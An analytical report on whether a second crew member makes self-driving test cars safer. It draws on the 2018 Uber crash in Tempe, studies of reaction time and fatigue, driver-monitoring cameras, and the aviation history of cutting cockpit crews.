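Studies of drivers give rough times for most steps of a warning, but none of the studies used in this report timed one person warning another in a test car.

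The passenger-seat operator has to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Green's *Seeing Pedestrians At Night* gives a normal reaction time of about 1.5 seconds for a pedestrian entering the lane. Green's *Let's Get Real About Perception-Response Time* mentions another popular value, 1.1 seconds, with 1.6 for the slowest drivers. The drivers in *Emergency Braking Evoked Brain Activities during Distracted Driving* were faster, averaging 0.94 seconds normally and 1.05 seconds when visually distracted. All these times are for drivers using their own controls, but starting to speak should take no longer.

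The operator may then wait to see whether the software will brake. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) calls a case like Tempe a silent failure, in which the software misreads a hazard and so never prompts the driver to take over. It cites an experiment in which people braked later in silent failures than when they were driving themselves. The slow case below allows one second for a passenger's wait, which is a guess.

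Uber's design made it especially dangerous for an operator to wait for the software to react. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second without sounding an alert, partly so that the operator could take over. In Tempe, that second began 1.2 seconds before impact.

A display of the car's planned path could help the passenger warn the driver sooner. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, Uber's software predicted that Herzberg would stay put or move along the next lane, so it did not plan to avoid her. A passenger who could see that plan would have had good reason to speak. According to Green's *Death By Uber 1*, Uber's two-person crews once had a similar routine, in which the driver called out obstacles such as bicycles and the passenger confirmed on a laptop that the system had detected them.

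The passenger then has to say the warning, and the driver has to respond to it. Arabian, Goodridge and Merat (2025), in *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, put 48 drivers in a simulated car that was steering itself at 60 mph. The screens went gray for at least four seconds. When the view returned, a stationary vehicle was three seconds ahead and a truck blocked one of the lanes beside it. A recorded voice said "left", "right" or "look", starting up to 0.6 seconds before the view returned. Each word lasted 0.4 seconds.

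When the warning was "left" or "right", drivers began steering 0.51 to 0.55 seconds after they could see the road, compared with 0.93 seconds when it was "look". The warning started on average 0.3 seconds before the road became visible, so drivers began steering about 0.8 seconds after the start of a "left" or "right" warning and 1.2 seconds after the start of "look". These drivers knew that every trial would end in an emergency, and they were steering rather than braking.

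Real test drivers have matched the faster time. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, examined reports from public-road tests in California and found that Google's and Mercedes-Benz's drivers took control an average of 0.83 seconds after an alert. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, report a much slower average of 2.72 seconds across published studies, many of which involved less urgent situations or drivers busy with something else. They also found that some people take far longer than the average.

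A spoken warning can itself delay the driver's reaction. In a survey described in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 86 percent of accident analysts thought a warning message could lengthen a driver's reaction, because the driver must first understand it.

| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger notices the hazard and starts to respond | 0.9 s | 1.5 s |
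| Passenger waits to see whether the software will react | 0 s | 1.0 s |
| Passenger says one word | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| Driver looks up, understands and starts to brake | 0.4 s | 1.5 s |
| Total | 1.7 s | 4.4 s |

The slow case uses ordinary reaction times for both people and assumes that the passenger was looking at the road, so it is not the worst case. If the passenger was typing a note, these times start only when they look up.

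| Where the passenger first notices Herzberg | Time to start braking, NTSB's method | Time to start braking, from distance | Fast warning (1.7 s) | Slow warning (4.4 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 243 feet away, leaving the curve | 1.9 s | 2.7 s | Car stops in time | Driver brakes after the impact |
| 350 feet away, at first detection | 3.5 s | 4.3 s | Car stops in time | Car reaches her path at about 11 mph |

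In the last case, Herzberg would probably have escaped. Green estimated that she was walking at 6.3 feet per second, and the braking would have given her another 0.6 seconds, enough to move about four feet farther.

Skipping the one-second wait would cut the slow warning to 3.4 seconds, which just meets the NTSB's limit for someone who noticed the pedestrian at 350 feet, so a company can gain a lot by telling the passenger to speak at once.

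The drawback is more false alarms, because the software would have handled many of those hazards. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, cite studies in which false alarms made people less likely to respond to warnings. They also cite simulator studies in which warnings still sped up braking when more than 20 percent were false.

In one experiment, people watched dashcam videos and pressed a key to show which side a hazard was on. They responded about 0.2 seconds earlier when warning beeps started half a second before the hazard than when the beeps started with it. Even beeps that started 0.1 seconds after the hazard were better than none. This favors having the second crew member call out "person left" early rather than wait until the danger is certain.

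The choice of word also matters. Spoken warnings such as "danger" make drivers brake sooner than plain tones, according to *A Comparison of Different Informative Vibrotactile Forward Collision Warnings*, but they can also cause more needless braking. "Left" is quick to say, but it could mean the hazard is on the left or that the driver should steer left. Arabian and colleagues told their drivers before each drive which meaning to expect, and a test crew would also need to agree on one.

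### When Herzberg became noticeable

This assumes that the passenger would have noticed Herzberg by the time the car left the curve, which Green disputes. Tempe police placed an officer with a bicycle on the road, and a colleague driving toward her saw her from 637 feet. The police then reduced that distance to 143 feet, or 2.2 seconds before impact, to allow for ordinary drivers not expecting a pedestrian. Green objects that when the car was 637 feet away, Herzberg was not yet standing where the police put their officer. Applying the same reductions to the NTSB's 350 feet leaves 79 feet, or about 1.25 seconds.

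If the police's figure is right, an attentive driver with a reaction time of 0.9 seconds could still have stopped, but a driver who needed a warning could not. Even with the fast warning, the driver would have started braking only 0.5 seconds before impact, and the car would have hit her at about 32 mph. If Green's figure is right, no warning would have helped.

Green also argues that a pedestrian on a collision course is hard to notice because she stays at nearly the same angle from the driver until the last 0.5 to 0.75 seconds. A passenger would have had the same problem, but at her walking speed that angle was about six degrees left of straight ahead, which is not far for someone whose job is to look around.

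The police's reductions also halve the distance to account for surprise, which seems too much for a trained lookout. Uber's training included dummies that simulated jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered real ones. Without the halving, Green's distance increases from 79 feet to about 157 feet. A fast warning would then have cut the impact speed to about 25 mph, but would not have stopped the car in time.

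### Whether half a second would have been enough

Raj Rajkumar, who led research on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told CityLab soon after the crash that Herzberg's death might have been avoided if the driver had seen her half a second earlier. He gave this as a reason to have a second person in the car.

If the operator had looked up half a second earlier, she would have had about 1.5 seconds before impact. A driver with a reaction time of 0.94 seconds would then have started braking 0.56 seconds before impact and hit Herzberg at about 31 mph instead of 39. The impact would have had more than a third less energy, so Herzberg might have lived. But the actual operator was slower. She began to steer about a second after looking up and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. If she had done both half a second earlier, she would still have braked after hitting Herzberg.

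In Volvo's simulation, automatic braking that started only 1.4 seconds before impact usually gave Herzberg time to walk out of the car's path. This supports Rajkumar less than it may seem to, because a person who looks up 1.5 seconds before impact cannot brake by 1.4 seconds. To brake by then, a driver with an average reaction time would have had to look up about a second earlier than the operator did. For the fast warning to stop the car, the passenger would have had to notice Herzberg at least 2.8 seconds before impact.

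### Higher speeds and later hazards

A faster car reaches a hazard sooner and needs more distance to stop. The table shows how long a driver can wait to brake after a hazard comes into view and still stop before reaching it, at the braking rate from Tempe.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Hazard appears at 243 feet | Hazard appears at 100 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 23 feet | 6.0 s | 2.1 s |
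| 35 mph | 44 feet | 3.9 s | 1.1 s |
| 44 mph | 70 feet | 2.7 s | 0.5 s |
| 55 mph | 110 feet | 1.6 s | Cannot stop |

When a hazard is 243 feet away, even the slow warning lets the driver stop in time at 25 mph, the limit Uber adopted after the crash. At 55 mph and the same distance, the fast warning comes slightly too late. When a hazard appears at 100 feet, a fast warning comes in time at 25 mph but not at 35 mph, where a driver who sees the hazard directly can still stop.

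Warning the driver adds at least 0.8 seconds to the passenger's reaction time, so it helps only when the passenger notices the hazard more than that long before the driver does. The passenger has a long head start if the driver is looking at a phone, but almost none if both people are watching when a child runs out from behind a parked van.

Uber's March 2017 crash in Tempe was closer to the case of the child, because a line of traffic hid a turning Honda from the operator. The Honda's driver could not brake in time either, according to a statement quoted by Consumer Watchdog. At 38 mph, the Uber car's speed, even a fast warning comes in time only if the hazard is at least about 147 feet away.

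### A brake within the passenger's reach

A passenger with a second brake pedal linked to the driver's, like an instructor's in a driving-school car, would not have to speak or wait for the driver. The fast case would fall from 1.7 seconds to 0.9, and the slow case from 4.4 to 2.5. The slow case would then meet the 2.7-second limit for a hazard noticed at the end of the Tempe curve, but not the NTSB's stricter limit. To brake that quickly, the passenger would have to keep a foot ready over the pedal and stop taking notes near hazards.

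A stop button leaves the feet free and suits a monitor who sits on the passenger side of a robotaxi, but in an emergency it has to make the car brake hard. If it commands a gentle stop at 0.3 g, a car at 44 mph needs about 216 feet, so the passenger in Tempe would have had to press it within 0.4 seconds of leaving the curve.

A passenger could reach the red knob that switched off Uber's automated driving system, but the NTSB does not say that the knob applied the brakes. If a passenger had pressed it while the driver was looking at a phone, neither the driver nor the system would have been controlling the car.

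A second brake pedal could cause a similar problem. In Uber's car, any braking by the operator switched off the ADS, including its steering. If a linked pedal had the same effect, a passenger who braked on a curve would leave the steering to a driver who might not be looking. Designers would need to keep the automated steering on until the driver takes the wheel.

Full dual controls, including a second steering wheel, would let the passenger take over completely, but the two people could also work against each other. If both brake, little harm is done. If one brakes hard while the other swerves, the tires may not have enough grip for both. If the driver accelerates to clear an intersection while the passenger brakes, the car may stop in front of crossing traffic. Each may also fail to act because the other seems to be acting.

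Airline pilots announce who has control so that they don't both operate the controls at once. At 0.4 seconds a word, "I have control" takes 1.2 seconds to say, and a car at 44 mph covers 77 feet in that time, more than its stopping distance. So a test crew would have to divide the controls beforehand, for example by giving the passenger only a brake and leaving all steering to the driver.

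## Whether company keeps the driver attentive

A second crew member can warn the driver of something the driver has missed, but might do more good by making the driver less likely to pick up a phone, daydream or fall asleep in the first place. The NTSB suggested this when it called Uber's second operator "a reminder of the vehicle operator's responsibilities", but it offered no measurements to support the idea. The evidence comes from a few incidents, operators' own accounts and experiments on drivers who talk to passengers.

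### Long hours alone

Ryan Kelley and the former Tempe operator told CityLab that they worked shifts of 8 to 10 hours with one scheduled 30-minute lunch break, often repeating the same loop. "There's no interaction with other humans," Kelley said. He could listen to music or sit in silence. Hours into a night shift, he did not always trust himself in the car. The Tempe operator said it was tempting to look away because the car would react if anything happened. Uber said operators could rest for 10 to 15 minutes whenever they needed to, but Kelley felt some managers wanted him to skip breaks and cover more miles.

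Quartz's *Waymo’s self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep* relays a similar account from an operator who worked alone for 10 to 11 hours at a time, sometimes well past midnight. This operator could also take breaks freely, but found it hard to concentrate for so long with nobody to talk to and little to do but watch the road.

These accounts don't separate the effect of being alone from the other things that make the job tiring. A second person gives the driver someone to talk to but doesn't make the shift shorter or the route less familiar.

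*Work with AI and Work for AI* (Chu, Zong and colleagues, 2023) reports a very different experience among 26 safety drivers who had worked for eight companies in China. Twenty-four said supervising the car took much more attention than driving it themselves. Few said their attention faded, and some said it grew sharper the longer they drove. They usually drove for no more than an hour at a time, on unpredictable city streets. Some tests had only a safety driver aboard and others added one or more engineers, but the study did not compare the two.

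Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the drivers may have been reluctant to admit lapses. But if the drivers were candid, short spells on busy roads may keep a person attentive without company, and a colleague would matter most on the long, repetitive drives that Uber's operators described.

### Phone use at Uber

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones. According to the NTSB, the company dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although Uber's disciplinary policy called for dismissal. An operator who knew this could reasonably have expected to keep the job after a first offense.

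These figures don't show whether working alone led to the violations. Uber stopped requiring a second operator in September and October 2017, about halfway through the eleven months, and the NTSB's report does not date the individual cases or list who else was in the car. Uber's fleet was also covering more miles by the end of the period, which gave operators more chances to break the rule.

The way Uber found the violations is a bigger problem. Supervisors rarely checked the cabin video, and usually did so only after somebody had reported a possible violation. Uber recorded a check only when it revealed a violation, so nobody can calculate what share of checks found one. When Uber removed the second operator, it also lost the person best placed to report the driver. A large increase in violations could therefore have left the recorded total unchanged. As an invented example, suppose Uber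 learned of one violation in 5 when crews had two people, and one in 20 when operators worked alone. Nine recorded cases in each period would then mean 45 violations before the change and 180 after it.

The Tempe crash shows how much a lone operator could do unnoticed. Rafaela Vasquez's account streamed a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covered the whole trip, including 39 minutes on public roads. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone. On an earlier pass along the stretch of Mill Avenue where the crash later happened, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, long enough for a car at 40 mph to travel about 1,550 feet.

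The center console is between the front seats, so a colleague could hardly have missed the phone. An operator would also be unlikely to start a television show beside a colleague who might report it. But this is one case, and it doesn't show how the same operator behaved with a colleague in the car. No colleague ever reported her, even during the months when Uber still required two people in each car. She may have followed the rules when someone was beside her, or her colleagues may have seen lapses and said nothing.

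### The Waymo driver who fell asleep

In June 2018, a Waymo minivan with one safety driver aboard hit the median of a freeway near the company's office in Mountain View, California. Quartz, summarizing a report by The Information, says the driver appeared to doze off after about an hour. His foot touched the gas pedal, which switched off the self-driving software, and he did not take the wheel. He did not respond to a bell signaling that the car was in manual mode, or to a second alert. The collision roused him but hurt nobody, and he drove back to the office.

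Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Self-Driving Car Crashed After Driver Dozed Off Back In June* attributes the account of the driver falling asleep to unnamed people, some of whom claimed to have seen the video. Waymo confirmed moderate damage to a tire and the bumper and said it was constantly improving its practices, including those for keeping drivers attentive.

Waymo then began putting two drivers in each car on night shifts. At a company meeting about the crash, someone asked whether drivers were spending too long on the road and was told that drivers could take a break whenever they needed one, which relies on tired drivers to notice their own fatigue.

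A colleague could have helped if they had noticed the driver nodding off while the software was still steering. Once his foot had switched the software off, there was little time left. At 60 mph, a car pointing one degree away from its lane moves six feet sideways in about four seconds. The two alerts didn't wake him, but a colleague might still have done so by shouting or shaking his arm.

It is not known whether the new rule reduced drowsiness. Efrati (2018) reported in *Waymo’s Cars Play It Safer After Incidents and ‘Driver Fatigue’* that Waymo also became more cautious with its safety drivers in general that year, so fewer recorded incidents afterward would not have shown that the second driver was responsible.

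### What colleagues miss or overlook

Four years later, Waymo employees published a less hopeful view of the second person. Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues (2022), in *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, describe how a company should prevent, detect and respond to fatigue in its test operators, whom they call specialists. They write that two specialists in a car are "not a sufficient guard against fatigue" unless the company has other protections too. They base this on Waymo's own observations and on listening sessions with specialists, which revealed several problems:

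- The passenger-seat specialist faces forward and sees the driver from the side, so has no clear view of the driver's face. Other work can also keep that person from noticing subtle signs that build up over time.
- Specialists took some pride in not looking tired in front of a colleague, and were reluctant to report a colleague they felt close to.
- They tended to time extra breaks to suit their colleague's needs instead of their own.
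- They tended to assume they were fine until the other person said otherwise, so they felt less responsible for recognizing their own fatigue.
- The second specialist also gets tired, especially if watching the driver is that person's only job.

Pride can make a driver sit up straight beside a colleague, but it can also make the driver hide fatigue and keep driving. Company probably works better against phone use than against drowsiness, because drivers can't choose to stop being sleepy the way they can choose to leave a phone alone.

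Favaro and colleagues give no figures for how often any of this happened, and Waymo saves money if it can safely test with one person per car. But their conclusion is modest, and they still want second specialists to speak up about fatigue. They recommend that new specialists start in pairs and work alone only after an assessment, and that employers reassess anyone who has frequent or severe episodes of fatigue before allowing solo work.

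Uber's record suggests that operators don't always cover for one another. The company encouraged them to report their own and their peers' violations, and such reports prompted most of its video checks. The NTSB does not say how many came from someone in the same car, which matters because it is easier to report a stranger in another car than a partner one will ride with again.

At some of the Chinese companies, experienced drivers trained new ones and took responsibility for any accident a new driver caused, a driver told Chu and colleagues. This gives the experienced driver a strong reason to correct the new driver's lapses, but also a reason to hide minor incidents from the company.

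### Whether conversation helps

Company could also keep a driver alert by relieving boredom, mostly through talk. Much of the research on talking while driving concerns phones. *Talking on the Phone While Driving*, a review of 83 driving-simulator studies, found that phone conversations make people drive worse.

A 2008 experiment by Drews, Pasupathi and Strayer compared phone calls with talking to a passenger. According to EHS Today, the 41 participants, mostly young adults, drove in a simulator, and even hands-free calls significantly impaired their driving. The University of Utah's *Drivers distracted more by cell phones than by passengers* explains that passengers, unlike callers, often talked about the surrounding traffic, which could help the driver keep track of it. Drivers also talked more on the phone than to a passenger. The researchers suggested that they may do this to control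 the conversation, because really listening takes more effort.

*Driving while conversing* tested why passengers are less distracting than phone callers. The researchers modified a phone to emit warning tones, and the resulting conversations resembled those with a passenger. People using this phone drove nearly as well as people who were not talking. The researchers attributed the benefit to adjusting the conversation to the traffic, not to the other person's presence in the car.

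In a two-person test crew, the operator in the passenger seat has to watch the road while talking to provide the benefit the experiments found. An operator who is typing a note sees no more of the traffic than a caller does, and may ask the driver a question just as a cyclist pulls out.

Even a passenger who can see the road may not help. Rivardo, Pacella and Klein (2008), in *Simulated Driving Performance is Worse with a Passenger*, found that people drove worst with a normal passenger, and no differently with a "blind" passenger than with no passenger. The researchers had expected the opposite. This may be because the participants chatted about vacations and took the task casually, but a test crew that has driven the same loop many times may be just as casual.

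The drivers in these experiments were steering the car themselves, so conversation competed with driving for their attention. An operator monitoring an automated car may instead have too little to do. Favaro and colleagues cite research suggesting that people perform best with moderate stimulation, so a chat could help on an empty road and do harm at a crowded junction. They list conversation and singing among the activities a supervisor might suggest to a tired operator.

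*Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) describes a test-track experiment in which an automated car drove participants around a dull circuit for seven three-minute laps, to induce fatigue from having nothing to do. For some of them, a conversational agent based on a large language model started talking at a set point on the route. The researchers told participants not to chat with the safety driver who was also in the car, because this could have distorted the measurements of fatigue and of the agent's effect. They evidently thought ordinary conversation might keep people alert. If software can do the same, relieving boredom is a weaker reason to pay for a second person.

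An engineer in the passenger seat can also give the driver more to do. One driver told Chu and colleagues that engineers were too busy to handle everything during a test, so they taught him some code and he helped them tune the program. He often asked them why they tuned things as they did. Another driver built relationships with friendly engineers so that they would ask to work with him. Working with engineers this way may make the job less monotonous, but if the driver helps while the car is moving, his attention is on the engineer's work instead of the road.

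### A camera in place of a colleague

After the Tempe crash, Uber fitted its cars with a system made by Nauto, a fleet-management company. One of its two cameras faced the road and the other faced the driver. If the driver looked away for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video and decided whether to act. Uber told the NTSB that it used the system for coaching.

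Whether such a chime would have prevented the Tempe crash depends on what "several seconds" means. Vasquez looked down for the last time about six seconds before the impact and looked up about five seconds later. With a three-second limit, the chime would have sounded three seconds before the impact. If she had then taken 1.5 seconds to look up, notice Elaine Herzberg and brake, the car could have stopped just in time. With a five-second limit, it would have sounded as she was already looking up. Either limit would have set off the chime during her 26.5-second look on the earlier pass, and a supervisor who saw that report promptly could have called her back.

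Short glances are harder to catch. A driver who repeatedly looks down for two seconds and up for two seconds spends half the drive looking away without reaching a three-second limit. Software can add up glances over a longer period, but a stricter alarm will also go off when the driver checks a mirror or a side street, and drivers may then learn to ignore it.

| Lapse | Colleague in the passenger seat | Camera that tracks the driver's gaze |
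|---|---|---|
| Watching a video | Sees or hears it at once, but may not object | Alerts after a long look |
| Many short glances down | May notice the pattern | May miss every one |
| Eyes closing | Has only a side view | Has a direct view of the face |
| Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere | May notice slow or missing replies | Usually misses it |
| Asleep | Can shout or shake the driver | Can sound an alarm and alert staff elsewhere |

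The lapse in the fourth row is the hardest to detect by either method. Favaro and colleagues cite research showing that a driver can look straight at a threat with both hands on the wheel and still not understand the need to act. They also recommend occasional spoken prompts when a specialist has had little to do for a while, to prevent or reduce the fatigue of passively watching an automated car. The specialist might answer a question about driving conditions by pressing a button on the steering wheel, and can ignore the prompt if they need to focus on the road. If they miss one prompt, the system can try another, and if they miss that too, someone can intervene. Such tasks raise alertness only briefly, so the system has to repeat them.

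Knowing about a camera does not by itself keep people attentive. In 2012 and 2013, Google let employees from outside its self-driving project, now Waymo, supervise an early system on freeways after two hours of training. They knew the company was monitoring them, yet some fell asleep for extended periods, and by the end every participant had clearly been inattentive at some point. Careless behavior appeared in 66 percent of sessions longer than 30 minutes, compared with 11 percent of those shorter than 15. Longer sessions allow more time for lapses, but that probably does not explain the whole difference. If the short sessions averaged ten minutes and lapses came at a constant rate, a session would have to last about an hour and a half to reach 66 percent. The participants were not trained test operators, who could lose their jobs for inattention. Still, a recording that somebody may watch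 later is a weaker deterrent than a person who can object immediately.

Waymo's framework is meant to give camera monitoring some of that immediacy. When the software detects drowsiness or distraction, it can alert the driver with a tone, a vibrating seat and a flashing light, and send live video to several trained people elsewhere. Each of them rates the driver's drowsiness independently, without knowing whether the video was flagged by the software or sent as a routine check. They have no friendship with the driver to protect, and they see the driver's face. If they agree that the driver is very tired, a supervisor can suggest a break or send someone to collect the driver and the car.

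Software has to do most of the monitoring because remote staff can't watch every driver at once. A person who spends one minute on each of 30 drivers returns to the first after half an hour, while a colleague in the car is there the whole time. Distance also limits what remote staff can do. The framework includes a second alert for a driver who may have switched off the automation by accident, for example by tapping the accelerator after a pothole. If the driver doesn't respond, support staff are notified, but unlike a colleague in the car, they can't shake a sleeping driver awake.

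A company can use both a second operator and a camera, as Uber did from December 2018. The NTSB concluded that the two together had begun to address Uber's poor oversight, but it did not judge how much each contributed. A camera also makes the second operator's job easier. When the supervisor automatically receives a report every time the driver looks away for too long, the second operator can say "eyes up" without having to decide whether to report a friend.

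## What happened when other industries cut their crews

Airlines began removing a crew member from the cockpit about half a century before Uber removed one from its test cars. The change took airlines much longer and left far more evidence.

### The flight engineer

Many airliners once carried a flight engineer, who sat behind the two pilots and looked after the engines, fuel and other systems. The job began on long flights to places without repair shops, according to the *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981). Pan American added a qualified mechanic to the crew of its flying boats in 1935. By 1947, airlines were arguing that domestic flights no longer needed flight engineers, but from 1948 federal regulators required one on any airliner certified for a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds.

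An aircraft's weight is a poor guide to its crew's workload. In 1965, the FAA began basing crew size on workload instead of weight, and it approved the Douglas DC-9 for two pilots the same year. Douglas had put all the flight controls within reach of either pilot and the indicators where either could see them, and had simplified other systems.

The thesis *Single Pilot Commercial Operations* concludes that new technology and a better understanding of human performance made each past crew reduction possible, by redistributing tasks among fewer people. A designer can give the departing person's work to a machine, drop it or hand it to whoever is left, and only the last option adds to the remaining crew's load. On the DC-9-80, the FAA counted ten changes that reduced the pilots' workload compared with the previous model, and nine of them eliminated a task the pilots used to do.

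The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, wanted to keep three people in the cockpit. It argued that two pilots could become overloaded when several things went wrong at once, that automation failed more often than manufacturers admitted, and that a third person looking out helped crews avoid other aircraft. The third person could also help if a pilot fell ill.

Manufacturers and airlines replied that a third person with too little to do would become bored and distract the others. They added that the engineer had a poor view outside, and that an engineer falling ill could be worse than one of two pilots falling ill, because a pilot might have to leave the controls to work the engineer's panel.

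Both sides had money or jobs at stake, but McLucas and colleagues thought both were sincere about safety. They also noticed that pilots tended to trust the crew size they were used to. Test-car operators may do the same, so their opinions of a new crew size are weak evidence until they have worked with it for a while.

The dispute over cockpit crew size lasted for years after two-pilot jets entered service. Boeing's 737 was approved to fly with two pilots in 1967, but federal arbitrators decided in 1970 that United Airlines should fly it with three. United did so until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. Pilots at another airline, Wien, went on strike in 1977 when the company cut its 737 crews to two.

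The FAA approved the DC-9-80 for two pilots in August 1980. The following March, President Reagan appointed McLucas, a former head of the FAA, and two other experts to review that decision and consider the next generation of jets. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981) reports that the review followed an agreement with ALPA that averted a walkout.

### What the task force found

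Before the FAA approved the DC-9-80, the agency and Douglas flight-tested it for more than 1,000 hours, examining crew workload directly or indirectly. In part of the program, two-pilot crews imitated airline service, flying for three days in a row, by day and night, through busy airspace, with more flying hours and landings than most airlines scheduled. Testers simulated equipment failures and the loss of a pilot. They recorded the cockpit on audio and video, and the pilots rated their own workload.

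ALPA had reasonable objections to these tests. The pilots worked for Douglas and the FAA, not for airlines. Douglas's main method counted visible actions, so it missed mental effort. Averaging the results could also hide short periods of overload. ALPA found many pilot errors in the daily logs, even though the workload had never been high. McLucas and colleagues accepted some of these criticisms but concluded that the tests had used the best methods then available.

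The task force also compiled its own list of 230 accidents involving scheduled US passenger jets. Investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor in 74 of them, and the table lists these as crew-related.

| US passenger jets, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
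| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and it came mostly from turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747, which a smaller crew would not have prevented. The crew-related rate was lower for two-person crews per departure but lower for three-person crews per hour, because the three-person aircraft flew longer trips. The rates imply that their flights averaged about 1.8 hours, compared with 0.9 hours for the two-person aircraft. McLucas and colleagues considered departures the better measure because most accidents happen near airports.

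The study concluded that the safety records were "statistically indistinguishable" and that two-person crews were therefore "at least as safe", which is a stronger claim. The rates in the table imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews. With so few accidents, the true rate per departure for two-person crews could have been anywhere from about half to about 1.4 times the rate for three-person crews. The data therefore rule out a much higher accident rate for two-person crews, but not a modestly higher one.

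Less serious events are more common, so they can reveal smaller differences, and three-person crews did better on some of them. Two-person crews reported significantly more departures from their assigned altitude. In 37 percent of the near-collisions that three-person crews reported noticing in time to act, the third person saw the other aircraft first. That is slightly more than an equal share among three people, even though the engineer had a poor view. The figure does not show how often the pilots would have seen the aircraft themselves a moment later.

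McLucas and colleagues gave these reports little weight because pilots had submitted them voluntarily and the task force often had to infer the crew size. They also noted that the differences did not appear in accidents or in recorded violations of flight rules. The violations are a useful check because 189 of them were crew-related, but accidents were too rare for the lack of a difference to be strong evidence.

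Some evidence also weighed against having a third crew member. The NTSB studied 17 approach and landing accidents, 12 of which involved three-person crews. The third person had warned the pilot about straying from the correct flight path in only two of those 12. Like other accident studies, this one leaves out flights where a warning prevented an accident.

The task force decided that adding a third person to the DC-9-80 was not justified on safety grounds, and that the new Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310 could potentially fly safely with two. Its members preferred to protect crews from distractions, improve air traffic control and train pilots to work together. ALPA later accepted two-person crews. The union says in *Aviation's Safeguard* that it did so only after rigorous testing had shown they were safe.

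International rules now require at least two pilots on large commercial aircraft, as *Single-pilot airline operations* explains. Two-pilot flying has been widespread for so long that removing the flight engineer is unlikely to have done great harm. However, this history does not show what a third person would have added, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also changed.

### What Uber had measured

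When the task force reported, airlines had flown jets with two-person crews for more than 14 years and over 19 million departures. Manufacturers had also redesigned the cockpit before removing the flight engineer, and regulators had watched two-pilot crews work in it.

Uber had redesigned one part of the job by replacing the laptop with a simpler tablet. But none of its stated reasons for moving to one-person crews came from a trial of them, and the NTSB later faulted its risk assessment. Uber could have copied the DC-9-80 tests cheaply. For a few weeks, some drivers could have done the whole job alone on full day and night shifts while a colleague sat silently in the back and recorded their lapses. Being watched would probably have made the drivers more careful, so poor results would have been especially informative.

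The arbitrators in United's case thought that two pilots should eventually be able to fly the 737, but that a third would add to safety while the aircraft was new. A test car's software is always new in this sense, because engineers keep changing it.

### One pilot instead of two

A third crew member can add little even if the second is very valuable. If each person independently missed one problem in ten, a second person would cut the share of problems that everyone misses from 10 percent to 1 percent, and a third would cut it only from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Real gains are smaller, but the second person should still usually add more than the third. The removal of the flight engineer, which reduced cockpit crews from three to two, is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a crew goes from two to one.

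NASA and the FAA tested that change in a Boeing 737-800 simulator. Werfelman (2018), in *Cutting Back?*, describes the experiment, which Bailey and colleagues reported in 2017. Thirty-six airline pilots, forming 18 crews, flew from Denver to Albuquerque in three arrangements:

- Both pilots were on duty throughout.
- One pilot rested, unable to see or hear the flight, until the other called for help.
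- One pilot flew alone.

The crews flew normal trips and six kinds of emergency. For each of the two emergencies described below, six crews worked in each arrangement. In both emergencies, a resting pilot could return to work only after two minutes.

In normal flight, pilots rated their workload almost the same whether they flew alone or in a pair. They still called solo flight unacceptable for safety, apparently because nobody could help if something failed. During emergencies, pilots had a significantly higher workload alone than when they flew in a pair or had a resting colleague who could return. Pilots flying alone dropped tasks, made mistakes and left out steps, but all landed safely. Pilots made errors in all three arrangements, and more alone than with a resting colleague. The researchers had not finished analyzing the errors when they published these results.

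One of two companion papers, *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure* by Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, describes a failure of one of the aircraft's two generators that left an autopilot working. Several warning lights came on, each with its own checklist. Only one checklist included the step of disconnecting the broken drive, which could otherwise do more damage or even cause an engine fire.

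| After the drive shaft failed | Two pilots | One pilot resting at first | One pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started with the right checklist | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Used it before landing | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Average time to start any electrical checklist | About 100 s | 241 s | About 100 s |
| Cabin lost pressure | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Lone pilots started a checklist as quickly as pairs did but were less likely to choose the right one. The second pilot may therefore have helped more with diagnosing the problem than with responding quickly. However, the sample was very small. Even if crew size made no difference, there would be about an 18 percent chance that two-pilot crews would start with the right checklist at least three times out of six.

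When one pilot was resting, the other usually waited for him before starting a checklist. Even after the researchers allowed for the two-minute delay, these crews were about 20 seconds slower than the others, because the flying pilot had to explain what was happening. A passenger-seat operator who looks up from a laptop has a similar problem on a much smaller scale, because they don't yet know what the driver knows.

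The second paper, *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Dual Generator Failure* by Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, covers a harder emergency in which both generators failed. The pilot had to fly without an autopilot, and the battery would last at least 30 minutes. Two-pilot crews started the correct checklist significantly sooner than the others, because one person could fly while the other found the page and read it. One lone pilot never extended the flaps and landed at 200 knots instead of about 140. That aircraft briefly ran off the side of the runway, as did one flown by a crew whose captain had been resting.

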